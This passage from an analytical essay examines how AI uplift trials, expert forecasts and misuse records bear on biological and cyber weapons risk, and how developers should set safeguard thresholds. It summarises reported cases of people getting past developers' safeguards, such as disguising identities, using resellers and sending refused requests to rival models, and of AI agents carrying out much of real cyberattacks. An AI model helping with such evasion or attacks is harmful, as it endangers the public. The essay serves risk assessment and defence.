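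Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that real chains contain a stage like this, which comes late and is at least tens of thousands of times harder than the earlier ones. On this view, AI can't make the stage easier because the obstacle is missing data about the outside world, which reasoning can't supply. Only well-resourced groups could then succeed, and uplift to novices at the earlier stages would hardly matter. The logic is sound if the stage is that hard, but Montague's figure is a judgement. The argument also covers only new agents capable of a global catastrophe, so it gives little reassurance about less ambitious attacks, which might not need that stage.

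### Anthropic's multiples

Peppin and colleagues point out that judging whether AI raises biological risk takes a sound threat model and a robust way to test it. Developers have had to set limits without much of either. In the system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic linked the results of its attack-planning trial to levels of risk. An uplift of 5 times or more would create "significant additional risk", and one of 2.8 times or less would keep risk acceptable. Controls averaged 25% of the points and people with Opus 4 averaged 63%, which is 2.53 times as high. For the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, the multiple was 1.70.

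Anthropic measured the scores but set the two limits by judgment. It attributes the limits to its threat analysis, and says that its best estimates of how uplift in a trial translates into real uplift "rely on a probabilistic model". The card does not describe that model, so outsiders can't check which stages it includes or how it combines them.

Anthropic calls trials of written plans much weaker proxies for real situations, and says it used a similar limit for them anyway to be conservative. That is conservative only if such trials overstate AI's real effect, but they can also understate it. Anthropic had little laboratory evidence on this question. Its *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 laboratory pilot with eight participants that found no sign of uplift. All the participants did surprisingly well, including those who had only the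 internet.

The Opus 4 trial also could not have reached the upper limit. Controls averaged 25%, so the multiple would have been only 4 even if everyone with AI had written a perfect plan. Anthropic gave an alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. If this means the difference between the two average scores, the trial could not have met it either, because the largest possible difference was 0.75.

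The model could have reached the lower limit, but the trial was too small to show whether it was above or below it. Anthropic gives each average as plus or minus 13 points. If that is the standard deviation and each group had nine people, the 95% interval for the multiple runs from about 1.8 to 3.6. If it is the standard error, the interval is much wider. Anthropic treated 2.53 as too close to the limit to rule out significant added risk, which was sensible given this uncertainty.

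A bigger problem is that it is unclear what the multiples refer to. If they refer to the chance of a completed attack, AI would need to multiply the chance of success at each of five unrelated stages by only 1.23 to reach 2.8, and by only 1.38 to reach 5. The Active Site estimate of 1.42 is above both, though its interval includes no effect. But if the multiples refer to points on a rubric, even a large one may not raise that chance. Every participant in the Opus 4 trial made critical failures, so people with the model could have scored 2.53 times as many points and still had no better chance of success.

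Anthropic's February 2026 policy puts less emphasis than before on pass-or-fail thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk, according to *RSP Evaluations*, a third-party summary. In June 2026, Anthropic said Claude Sonnet 5 gave "limited" uplift to people who could not otherwise develop chemical or biological weapons. This description avoids false precision, but it can't be used in the harm formula, which requires a number.

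### Experts' estimates of the whole chain

In Amazon's planning trial, Gupta and colleagues asked experts to estimate directly the probability that each stage of a plan would succeed, assuming all earlier stages had succeeded, and then the probability for the plan as a whole. In principle, multiplying the stage estimates gives the correct total, even when several stages depend on the same skills. But this works only if the experts picture the kind of attacker who would have reached each stage, who is probably more capable than average.

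Technical experts estimated that the biological plans people wrote with AI had an average 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties. Experts on terrorist operations estimated about 20%. Amazon compared the lower figure with a threshold based on historical plots. Both estimates were judgements about the same plans, yet they differed more than sevenfold, which is a larger factor than most of the uplift multiples that developers have published.

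The Forecasting Research Institute asked about the final outcome instead of each stage. In 2025 it surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the risk that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI systems reached several hypothetical capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Expected deaths would rise from at least 300 a year to at least 1,500.

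Both percentages are judgements, and the fivefold rise is not an estimate of uplift. The experts estimated the risk in a world where AI has these capabilities, and such a world would probably differ in other ways, such as having better biological tools of every kind. The question also combines all three terms of the harm formula, so a higher answer could reflect more expected attempts, a higher chance of success or deadlier outcomes.

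In the institute's later survey, Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to estimate the risk of a large outbreak given different hypothetical results on Active Site's core tasks. The median was 1.3% if half of the people with AI completed the tasks, compared with 0.3% if only about 5% did. A tenfold rise in laboratory success thus went with a little over a fourfold rise in risk. That is roughly the increase we would see if about a third of the existing risk grew in proportion to novices' success and the rest, which could come from trained people, states and accidents, stayed the same.

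The forecasters agreed much less about the starting point. Before they learned the trial's result, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or lower and another quarter put it at 1% or higher, a 200-fold difference. So far, trial results have shifted individual estimates only slightly compared with how much the forecasters disagree.

### A model with six inputs

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) made the judgements explicit by giving each input its own number. The model covers epidemics caused by individuals or very small groups. In the scenario below, AI coaches people in laboratory work and helps with attack planning. Sets of three numbers refer, in order, to people with PhDs in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and everyone else.

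| Input | Without this AI | With this AI | Where better evidence could come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000; 20 million; 200 million | Same | Population statistics |
| Share who could do the laboratory work | 20%; 1%; 0.1% | 40%; 11%; 1% | Laboratory trials, in part |
| Share caught or stopped | 33% to 67%, depending on the group | Same | Police and intelligence records |
| People who would try in a year, per million able to | 0.3; 0.03; 0.01 | 0.3; 0.06; 0.02 | Records of past attempts |
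| Chance that an attack starts an epidemic | 20% | Same | No direct test is possible |
| Deaths if it does | 2.5 million | Same | Past epidemics, loosely |

With these inputs, the yearly chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1.0%. Six experts and five forecasters who reviewed the work gave medians of 0.1% and 0.6%. Their agreement with the Forecasting Research Institute's first survey is less reassuring than it looks, because the institute also helped run this review.

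In the model, a large uplift in one group can produce a smaller rise in total risk. Among people with a bachelor's degree, the share able to do the laboratory work rises elevenfold and willingness to try doubles, so the group's contribution to the risk rises 22-fold. But total risk rises about sevenfold, because PhDs account for much of the original risk and their contribution only doubles.

A laboratory trial could inform the second row of the table. Righetti defines the AI scenario partly by a trial result: an increase of 10 percentage points in the share of science graduates who can do the work. In the Active Site trial, the upper end of the interval was a gain of about 7 points on the three core tasks. Mid-2025 models therefore probably did not meet this condition, at least for people with the participants' experience and eight weeks to work.

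The other effect of AI in the model is to double willingness to try among people without a PhD, and no trial can test this. Without that doubling, these groups would contribute half as much to the risk, however precisely researchers had measured their laboratory skills. The assumed rates of willingness are a few people per hundred million, so only records of real attempts could show whether they are roughly right.

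## What real attacks and misuse records can confirm

Real attacks are the only direct evidence about the hard endpoint, and there have been very few. In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Bleek counts only two known efforts by people outside governments to make and spread airborne biological weapons. These were Aum Shinrikyo's program in the 1990s and the anthrax letters of 2001. Both came long before language models, so they can't show how much AI helps. But they give some idea of what stops attackers, and therefore of what a trial should measure.

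### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons, and the head of its biological program had done doctoral studies in virology. Yet its biological attacks apparently harmed nobody. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack*, a paper on an earlier case, reports ten failed attempts by Aum.

The attacks most likely failed because the cult never had a harmful form of either agent it tried to use. Drawing on interviews with cult members in *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011), Bleek thinks they would probably have failed anyway. The members would have struggled to produce the material, would probably have exposed themselves to it, and would have released it too crudely to hurt many other people. Help with any one of these problems would therefore have changed very little.

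Aum lacked tacit knowledge, among other things. When the study came out, Danzig said, "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a news item from the think tank that published the study. He thought trained people could make chemical weapons by following a recipe, and Aum did kill people with a chemical weapon.

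Brent and McKelvey argue that people overrate tacit knowledge, citing Anders Behring Breivik, a Norwegian ultranationalist who made an explosive through complex chemical syntheses. His case fits Danzig's distinction because it involves chemistry. Breivik also advocated biological weapons in his manifesto. He may never have tried to make them, and Bleek notes that no evidence has emerged that he could.

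Aum also made mistakes that better laboratory skills would not have prevented. Its members tested one product on mice, saw no toxic effect, and released it anyway. They already had good evidence that the product didn't work, so a chatbot telling them the same thing may not have helped. Bleek blames the cult's incompetence about as much as the difficulty of the task, and warns that a later group may be more competent. Uplift trials measure whether people can do the work, not whether a group would notice that it had failed and change its plans.

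Failure also led the cult's leader to conclude that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to lure groups like his away from more effective weapons.

### The anthrax letters

The letters killed five people and made 17 others ill. The Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at a US Army biodefense laboratory, had acted alone. He died in 2008, before the department closed the case.

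According to Federal News Network's *One year after FBI closes Ivins case, doubts still linger*, the Justice Department wrote that the anthrax attacker "must have possessed significant technical skill". But the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011), which the FBI requested, found no scientific basis for estimating the skill needed to prepare the spores or the time it took, which could have been anything from a few days to several months. It also judged the scientific link between the letters and a flask at Ivins's laboratory weaker than the department had stated.

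If Bruce Ivins sent the 2001 anthrax letters, at least one successful attacker was an expert. But his job also gave him access to dangerous material, so the case doesn't show that the attack required an expert. Investigators spent about 600,000 hours on it and conducted more than 10,000 interviews, but we still can't determine from their findings whether a less skilled person with a chatbot could have done the same.

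A low-skill attack can also succeed if the aim is modest. In 1984, members of the Rajneeshee religious movement gave 751 people food poisoning, and nobody died. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* excludes this attack because the pathogen was not a potential weapon of war and the aim was to incapacitate people briefly. By its definition, the 2001 letters were the only successful attack with a highly dangerous pathogen in those 42 years.

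### How long a doubling would take to detect

One success in 42 years is a rate of about 0.02 a year, but with a single event the 95% interval runs from about 0.0006 to 0.13. Counting Aum, the Rajneeshees and the letters as one event each gives 0.07 a year. To keep the calculation simple, suppose we know that the rate without AI is exactly 0.1 a year.

If AI doubles this rate, T years should bring 0.2T attacks instead of 0.1T. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase with a one-sided test at the 5% level, the usual approximation requires

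0.1T = 1.645 × √(0.1T) + 0.84 × √(0.2T).

The left side is the expected number of extra attacks, and the right side allows for chance variation in the counts. The solution is about 80 years, in which we would expect 16 attacks instead of eight. The approximation gives slightly too short a period for such small counts. An exact calculation gives about 91 years, and analysts would need to see at least 15 attacks in that time to call the increase significant.

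Larger effects would show up sooner. A fivefold increase would take about 11 years to detect and a tenfold increase about three.

These figures are still too optimistic, because nobody knows the starting rate. If it is one attack in 42 years, detecting a doubling would take about 380 years. If analysts had to estimate a starting rate of 0.1 attacks a year from pre-AI records, they would need about 180 years of records from before AI and another 180 from after. Even then, they could not be sure that AI had caused the increase, because laboratory tools and political conflicts would have changed too.

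The lack of attacks is also weak evidence. No public record appears to describe a biological attack carried out with AI help in the four years since ChatGPT came out. If such attacks happened at an average rate of 0.1 a year, four years would pass without one about 67% of the time, compared with about 45% at a rate of 0.2 a year. Someone who thought these two rates equally likely should now lower the chance of the higher one from 50% to about 40%.

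Expert opinion can't make up for the lack of AI-assisted attacks to study. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom thought that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. The experts may be right, but they have no more attacks to base their judgment on than anyone else has.

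### Anthropic's five cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) provides the most detailed public evidence about AI use in worrying biological work. It describes five cases, all involving working scientists who were evading the company's access rules.

| Who was using Claude | What they used it for | What the biological safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| A platform serving dozens of life scientists, some linked to military institutes | A grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous | Blocked the application, though Claude later helped to edit other documents from the research |
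| A researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals | Several weeks of study planning, data analysis and editing | Confined the work to Anthropic's weaker models |
| A customer of an account reseller | A full grant application on how a family of viruses evades immunity, drafted in about an hour | Did not block it |
| A researcher in a state-supported program | A database of toxins and software to design new ones, for stated medical purposes | Left it largely unimpeded |
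| A researcher in a national program | Redesigning toxins, and writing progress reports that were vague on purpose | Left it largely unimpeded |

These cases show that scientists in state-linked programs disguise their identities to use American models, and that some use the models for research that could help a weapons program, but not that anyone was making a weapon. Anthropic says it does not assert that the scientists intended harm, and that the cases are not evidence "of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude".

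Outside experts interpret the cases differently. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the findings before publication, called them "chilling examples" of state-sponsored activity, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, that nobody can tell from the cases what relationship, if any, the research had to a weapons program. He said that hiding one's identity can be a sign of such a program, but can also mean that a scientist wants the best available tool. Koblentz's interpretation is safer on the published evidence, because Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries, which outsiders would need to investigate further.

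The cases provide even less evidence about uplift. Anthropic estimates that the bird flu researcher received limited, mostly clerical help. It based this judgement on reading the conversations, without a control group. Drafting a grant application in an hour clearly saved time, but it may not have changed what the laboratory went on to do.

The five cases are still useful for judging trials because they show which people and tasks the trials leave out. The users were trained scientists, several with access to laboratories, and they wanted help with funding applications, data analysis and study design. Most trials recruit novices or ask for a protocol, so they would miss much of this help.

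Another case in the same document, involving conventional weapons, comes closer to an observed outcome. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket and then test-fired one. The test appears to have failed, and within hours the group asked Claude why. Anthropic could see both the help and part of the result, which is rare. But it has no evidence that the group ever fielded a working weapon, and it cannot know how far the group would have got with human programmers instead of Claude.

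### Biases in misuse records

Failed attacks are easy to miss. When Aum sprayed anthrax bacteria from a Tokyo rooftop in 1993, neighbors made 118 complaints about the smell in one day, and officials took a sample. *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993* (Takahashi, Keim and colleagues, 2004) reports that the public did not learn it had been an attack until 1996, and that nobody tested the sample for the bacteria until 1999. Police discovered the attack only because they were investigating the cult's later chemical attack. If AI slightly improved hopeless attempts but they still failed, the public record might not change.

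Secrecy also hides evidence of attacks and misuse. *Anthrax revisited* says that investigators uncovered only a small part of Aum's program and only some of the evidence is public. AI companies have also said little about misuse. Anthropic believes that before its September disclosure, no private company had published evidence of potential misuse of its own platform for biological weapons.

Court records may not mention AI even when it played a part. *Ohio man charged for possessing dangerous biological weapon, ricin* (Phillips, 2026) reports an October indictment on charges of possessing a toxin. Prosecutors can usually prove possession without showing how someone learned to make the toxin. *Man Sues OpenAI Alleging ChatGPT Helped Wife Form Plot To Poison Him* (KNST AM 790, 2026) describes a lawsuit in which AI use is the central claim, but this is one party's allegation about a plot against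 one person.

Developers' records cover only the activity that developers can see. The platform in Anthropic's first case used a service that retains no customer data, and it sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the operator was back within days. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer leaves no record with any developer.

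These gaps can make recorded cases fall even as misuse rises. Suppose there are 100 cases of misuse one year, 60 of them on models that developers monitor, and developers detect and record half of those, or 30 cases. The next year misuse doubles to 200 cases, but better safeguards have pushed people to unmonitored models, so only 40 cases are on monitored ones. If developers still detect half of those, they record 20 cases, a third fewer than the year before.

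Better detection increases the number of recorded cases. Anthropic recently searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 biological research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A wider search would find more, even if nobody's behavior had changed.

Anthropic also points out that people who openly state a malicious aim are often unsophisticated, while more capable people disguise their work as ordinary research. A record of obvious misuse will therefore overrepresent novices. A record based on investigators' suspicions, like Anthropic's five cases, will probably include some innocent scientists.

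### Cyberattacks as a test

Cyberattacks are common enough for researchers to observe both uplift in trials and harm in the world. Suppose attackers exploit 1,000 software flaws in a typical year (an invented number). If the events were independent, analysts would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise as small as about 8% within a year.

A RAND trial for the UK AI Security Institute could supply one side of the comparison. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes 157 participants who attempted three simulated attacks between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use leading models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half had no AI.

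Unlike the biological trials, this one measured whether people completed an entire attack. Access to AI mostly made no statistically significant difference. On the easiest attack, it raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among participants with technical skills. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. Among those who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, but those differences were not significant either.

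The trial was too small to be conclusive. Even if all 157 participants had been novices, it would have had only about a 60% chance of detecting an 18-percentage-point gain when around half of people succeed. The models also refused at least one query from half of the participants who had access to them.

Novices gained most on the first questions in each attack. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave them some basic skills and the motivation to keep going, more than it helped with every later step. A trial that tested only the opening steps would therefore have measured more uplift than the complete attacks showed. Biological trials that test one early step could overstate uplift in the same way.

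The result went out of date within months. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to the agent Claude Code, running models available in April 2026. The human participants had eight hours, but Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with simple prompts and very little supervision.

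Real attacks from the same period look more like the second study than the first. Between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic found individuals and small groups using Claude to attack many victims at once. One criminal group exploited a flaw in a software company's product and took data from thousands of the company's customers. In another operation, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting login tokens from more than 40 corporate networks in about 34 hours. Anthropic says campaigns like these would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier.

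RAND's participants used chatbots for a few hours, while the criminals often used agents over weeks and some were already experienced, so the attacks do not show that the trial failed to predict them. Anthropic's cases also include only people it caught using AI, so they provide no comparison with attackers who did not use it. A larger set of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity has the same limitation. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), about two thirds of them used AI to write malware, but this does not show how many attacks succeeded because of AI.

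Nobody appears to have tested uplift results against real cyberattacks. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that AI developers and security teams build a widely accessible database of correlations between AI misuse and malicious cyber activity, which would be a first step. Researchers could then measure uplift separately for several types of attack and check whether the types with the most uplift became more common after a model's release. They would also have to account for defenders' use of AI. Sperisen and colleagues point out that their simulated targets did not fight back, and that better defense could offset some of the attackers' gains.

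Even if uplift trials predicted cyberattacks well, they might not predict biological attacks. An AI agent can carry out a computer intrusion itself, whereas a biological attack still requires someone to handle materials. A failed intrusion also usually wastes little time or money and gives quick feedback, while a failed biological experiment can take weeks and may injure the person doing it.

The number of attempts also matters. A hacker with a one-in-a-thousand chance against each of 5,000 targets is almost certain to break into at least one and should expect to break into about five. Someone with the same odds who can make only three attempts at a biological attack has about a 0.3% chance of succeeding at least once. An AI system that only made attempts faster and cheaper could do great harm in the first case but add little in the second, so the same uplift in a trial could have very different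 consequences.

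## What decisions a trial result can support

Developers have to choose safeguards long before attack records could show whether uplift trials predict attacks. A trial can still help them choose if they use its result in five steps, taking the first two before the trial begins:

1. State the decision and the threat it concerns. "Is this model dangerous?" is too vague. "Should we block detailed virology questions from unverified users, in case a novice working alone misuses the answers?" tells researchers whom to recruit and what to test.
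2. Fix the smallest effect that would change the decision.
3. Read the whole confidence interval and the success rates in both arms.
4. List the known biases and their directions, and work out how large they would have to be to reverse the decision.
5. Set a date or an event after which the result no longer counts.

The effect in the second step should come from weighing a safeguard's benefits against its harms. In the earlier invented case, attacks kill an average of 36 people a year without AI. If AI multiplies the chance of success by R, it adds 36 × (R − 1) deaths a year. Suppose a safeguard would prevent half of these added deaths, and its harms, such as blocked medical research, are as bad as nine deaths a year. The safeguard is then worthwhile if 18 × (R − 1) is more than 9, so R must be above 1.5. That threshold applies to completed attacks. If AI helped equally at five unrelated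 stages, a ratio of only about 1.08 at each would reach it, and no trial so far could have detected so small an effect.

The effect size at which a developer would act also determines how informative a null result is. The Active Site trial gave a clear negative for a developer who would act only on a gain of 15 percentage points, because the upper end of its interval was a gain of about 7 points. But it left the question open for a developer who would act on a doubling of the success rate.

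A developer with a finished model has to decide whether to release it, even if it has not run a trial. Romero-Severson and colleagues disagree, arguing that regulators and designers do not currently face a "go/no-go" choice that needs a single answer, so uplift studies should describe how AI changes people's behavior.

Success rates matter in the third step because safeguards on a model can remove only the risk that the model adds. A comment on Righetti's essay *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* (2024) considers a trial in which most people succeed both with and without AI. That result would be bad news, but safeguards on the model would probably be the wrong remedy, and controls on materials might reduce the risk more.

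For the fourth step, *STREAM (ChemBio)* gives the example of a trial that recruits employees of AI companies. They may be more technically sophisticated than many attackers, so the trial may overstate what those attackers would gain.

### Four kinds of result

Suppose a developer has set its limit at a risk ratio of 1.5 for a harmless laboratory task.

A precise null has an interval entirely below the limit. If 200 of 400 controls and 204 of 400 people with AI complete the task, the ratio is 1.02, with an interval from about 0.89 to 1.17. The developer can reasonably decide against extra safeguards for this threat. Even at the top of the interval, that decision would change only if biases had lowered the ratio by a further factor of about 1.3. But a null among novices doesn't justify relaxing safeguards against trained people. It also doesn't justify removing safeguards that were on during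 the trial, since participants might have received more help without them.

An imprecise null has an interval that includes both no effect and effects above the limit, as in the Active Site trial. After such a result, the developer should do roughly what it would have done without the trial, including keeping any planned safeguards, but it has good reason to run a larger trial. Suppose someone thought beforehand that AI was equally likely to double the odds of success or to do nothing. After a null from a trial with 36% power to detect the doubling, that person should lower the probability of a doubling from 50% to about 40%. A null from a trial with 90% power would lower it to about 10%.

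If a trial finds a gain on written tasks and nobody has run a laboratory trial, the developer should adopt safeguards that are cheap and easy to reverse, start building stronger ones, and arrange a laboratory trial. If a laboratory trial has already found no gain, the response depends on how precise that result was. A precise null suggests that practical work remains the obstacle for those participants. An imprecise null doesn't rule out a practical gain, so the written gain is still a warning. In either case, the written gain does not show that more attacks would succeed, so on its own it is weak support for something as costly as a pause in development.

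A gain in the laboratory calls for a stronger response. If 5 of 100 controls and 20 of 100 people with AI succeed, the ratio of success rates is 4, with a confidence interval of about 1.6 to 10, all above the limit. The developer should then have effective safeguards in place before offering the model widely, and should withhold the model's weights if it had planned to publish them. The result doesn't mean that attacks will quadruple. It also doesn't show that one developer's safeguards will reduce the risk much, because attackers may be able to download an equally capable model from someone else.

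### When failure on an easier task is reassuring

Righetti's essay describes a "weird one-directionality" in tests of dangerous capabilities. If an AI system fails such a test, it is probably safe, but if it passes, people can still dispute whether it is dangerous.

An uplift trial is reassuring when most people fail even with AI's help. If only 3% of people with AI complete an easy task, few people like them could complete the real one with the same help. Finding no difference between the arms is not enough, because if 95% of both arms complete the easy task, AI might still help greatly with harder steps that the task leaves out.

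Active Site's tasks were easier than a real project, and the researchers had simplified the cloning. Yet only 5.2% of participants with AI completed the core tasks, which is somewhat reassuring about novices using mid-2025 models.

That reassurance is weaker if participants failed to get the models' full help (poor elicitation). Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk", partly because novices may learn to get more from the models. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices often did worse on computer tasks than the models they were using. If participants also fail with an experienced user's help, poor elicitation is a less likely explanation for the failure.

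A null result can stop being reassuring when newer models are released. The 2025 null result is no longer evidence about current models, because 2026 models avoid several of the errors that Rodriguez and colleagues found. A finding of gains in the laboratory should stay relevant for longer, because a newer model is unlikely to help less unless its safeguards are better.

### Amazon's threshold

Amazon set a rule before its 527-participant planning trial for deciding whether a model provides "material uplift", and Gupta and colleagues published the rule in July 2026. A model qualifies if it improves at least one measure of the plans, and the improvement is both statistically significant and at least 10% of the measure's range. Both conditions must hold when comparing people who planned with the model to people who planned without it, and when comparing people's own plans before and after they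 revised them with the model.

Amazon added other criteria. One was whether experts rated at least 10% of the model's instruction as expert-level. Another compared experts' estimates of each plan's chance of success with the success rate of past plots.

| Type of weapon | Material uplift | Expert-level instruction | Chance of delivering the weapon (threshold) | Chance of mass casualties (threshold) |
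|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% (55%) | 11% (3%) |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% (26%) | 2.6% (4%) |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% (7%) | 21% (2%) |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% (17%) | Not assessed |

For nuclear plans, the chance of delivery refers to delivering nuclear material.

Amazon fixed the rule in advance, so it could not choose a convenient threshold after seeing the scores. Requiring both comparisons also guards against the effect of the extra time people had to revise their plans. The radiological result led Amazon to add safeguards and test again.

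Amazon's rule is better at preventing false alarms than at catching dangerous models. If a model's true uplift on a measure were exactly 10% of the range, the observed difference would fall below 10% about half the time by chance, and the rule would record no material uplift on that measure. A more protective rule would clear a model only if the whole uncertainty interval lay below 10%. Amazon's rule could also miss a model that helps people write plans but not improve them. Gupta and colleagues found that these two effects can go in opposite directions.

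Nothing connects 10% of a rating scale to a particular increase in attacks. Another problem is that the thresholds based on past plots are highest where past attackers succeeded most often. Chemical plotters used their weapon in about 55% of recorded cases, so a chemical plan needs an estimated 55% chance of delivery to count as reliable, while a radiological plan needs only 7%. The chemical plans, at 11%, would have passed the radiological threshold. For biological weapons, none of the 89 recorded plots caused 100 casualties, so Amazon based its 4% threshold on the four that caused at least ten.

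### A rival model as the comparison

In the Beam trial, Reflection AI used a rival model as the comparison to see how much a release would add to the existing danger. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot with a similar design outside weapons research. METR randomly assigned people to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. People with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour performance after about 4.4 hours, which is 1.8 times as fast. Like the Beam trial, the pilot did not compare people using AI with people working without it.

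Reflection AI rates a model's risk as "Limited" if the model does not materially expand the threats compared with similar open models. The danger is that small increases can accumulate. If each new model makes people 1.2 times as likely to succeed as the previous one did, every release stays below a limit of 1.5, but after five releases people are about 2.5 times as likely to succeed as they were at the start.

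Adding a comparison group with internet access but no AI would show the total uplift from AI, including models already available. Developers could then set one limit on the uplift their model adds beyond what rival models provide and another on the total. If the total is already too high, withholding one more model may achieve little, but governments would know they need other defenses, such as controls on materials.

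### Trials every six months

Laboratory trials are too slow to run before every release. Companies usually have a few days to a few weeks between the end of training and deployment, according to a February 2026 commentary for METR by Righetti, a senior author on the Active Site trial. Four new frontier models came out during that eight-week trial, and at that pace about a dozen more would appear in the next six months.

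Righetti therefore proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year to check the quick tests that developers run on each model. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (2025) suggests which quick tests to begin with. It describes the Virology Capabilities Test as much more informative than LAB-Bench or textbook-style questions, because it covers practical knowledge relevant to making pathogens.

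The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, so two a year would cost about $3.8 million, and perhaps less once a team has the equipment and experience. Righetti thinks a shortage of people who can run such trials is a bigger obstacle than money, and suggests that AI companies pool their funding or that government institutes run the trials. If evidence were needed continuously, researchers could keep recruiting new participants as models come out.

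The proposal resembles the confirmatory trials required after accelerated drug approval. Those trials measure whether patients benefit, but a laboratory trial still stops far short of an attack. A drug, unlike an AI model, also stays the same while researchers study it. The FDA can withdraw approval if the benefit doesn't appear. Righetti accepts that half-yearly trials make sense only if developers can largely reverse a release and the risk is tolerable in the meantime. A company can tighten the safeguards on a model it hosts, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded.

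Aducanumab's maker abandoned its confirmatory trial, and a developer could likewise delay or drop a promised uplift trial. To prevent this, developers could commit in advance to stricter safeguards if an old result expires before a new one replaces it.

### Evidence first or safeguards first

Some people want trial evidence before developers or governments impose burdensome restrictions. Righetti argues in a 2024 essay that good scores on knowledge tests can't justify locking down a model's weights or pausing development, because everyone who would have benefited from the model would lose out. The essay cites Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that a liberal state should not restrict freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that explanations matter most when a policy is burdensome and its burdens fall unevenly.

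Righetti's essay proposes settling such disputes by agreeing in advance on a trial demanding enough to convince skeptics. Non-experts would get $50,000 each, a secure garage-style laboratory and perhaps three months to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Half of them would have AI mentors. People would still have to agree on what success rate counts as alarming, and Righetti asks whether it would be 5% or 50%.

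The main weakness of waiting for evidence is the delay. Active Site's participants began work in June 2025, and the results came out in February 2026. A company that started building safeguards only then would have needed a team of engineers to spend months more developing the filters that block dangerous requests.

Righetti's later commentary urges companies to build safeguards before trials show an urgent need for them. Using safeguards early lets developers find weaknesses and block fewer legitimate scientific questions. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic took this approach with Claude Opus 4, releasing it with stronger safeguards, which it called "precautionary and provisional", because it could not clearly rule out the risk.

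The two positions conflict less than they seem, because restrictions differ in how much of a burden they impose and how easy they are to undo. Narrow filters on a hosted model impose a relatively small burden and can be loosened later, so a gain on written tasks, or even an imprecise null result, is enough to justify them. A long pause in development imposes a far greater burden and needs stronger evidence, such as a clear laboratory gain and a plausible account of how it would lead to attacks.

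Withholding an open-weight model deprives people of its benefits, but the developer can still publish the weights after a reassuring trial. If it publishes them first and the trial then finds a large gain, it can't take them back. When a large gain is plausible and a trial could confirm or rule it out within months, the developer should wait for the result.
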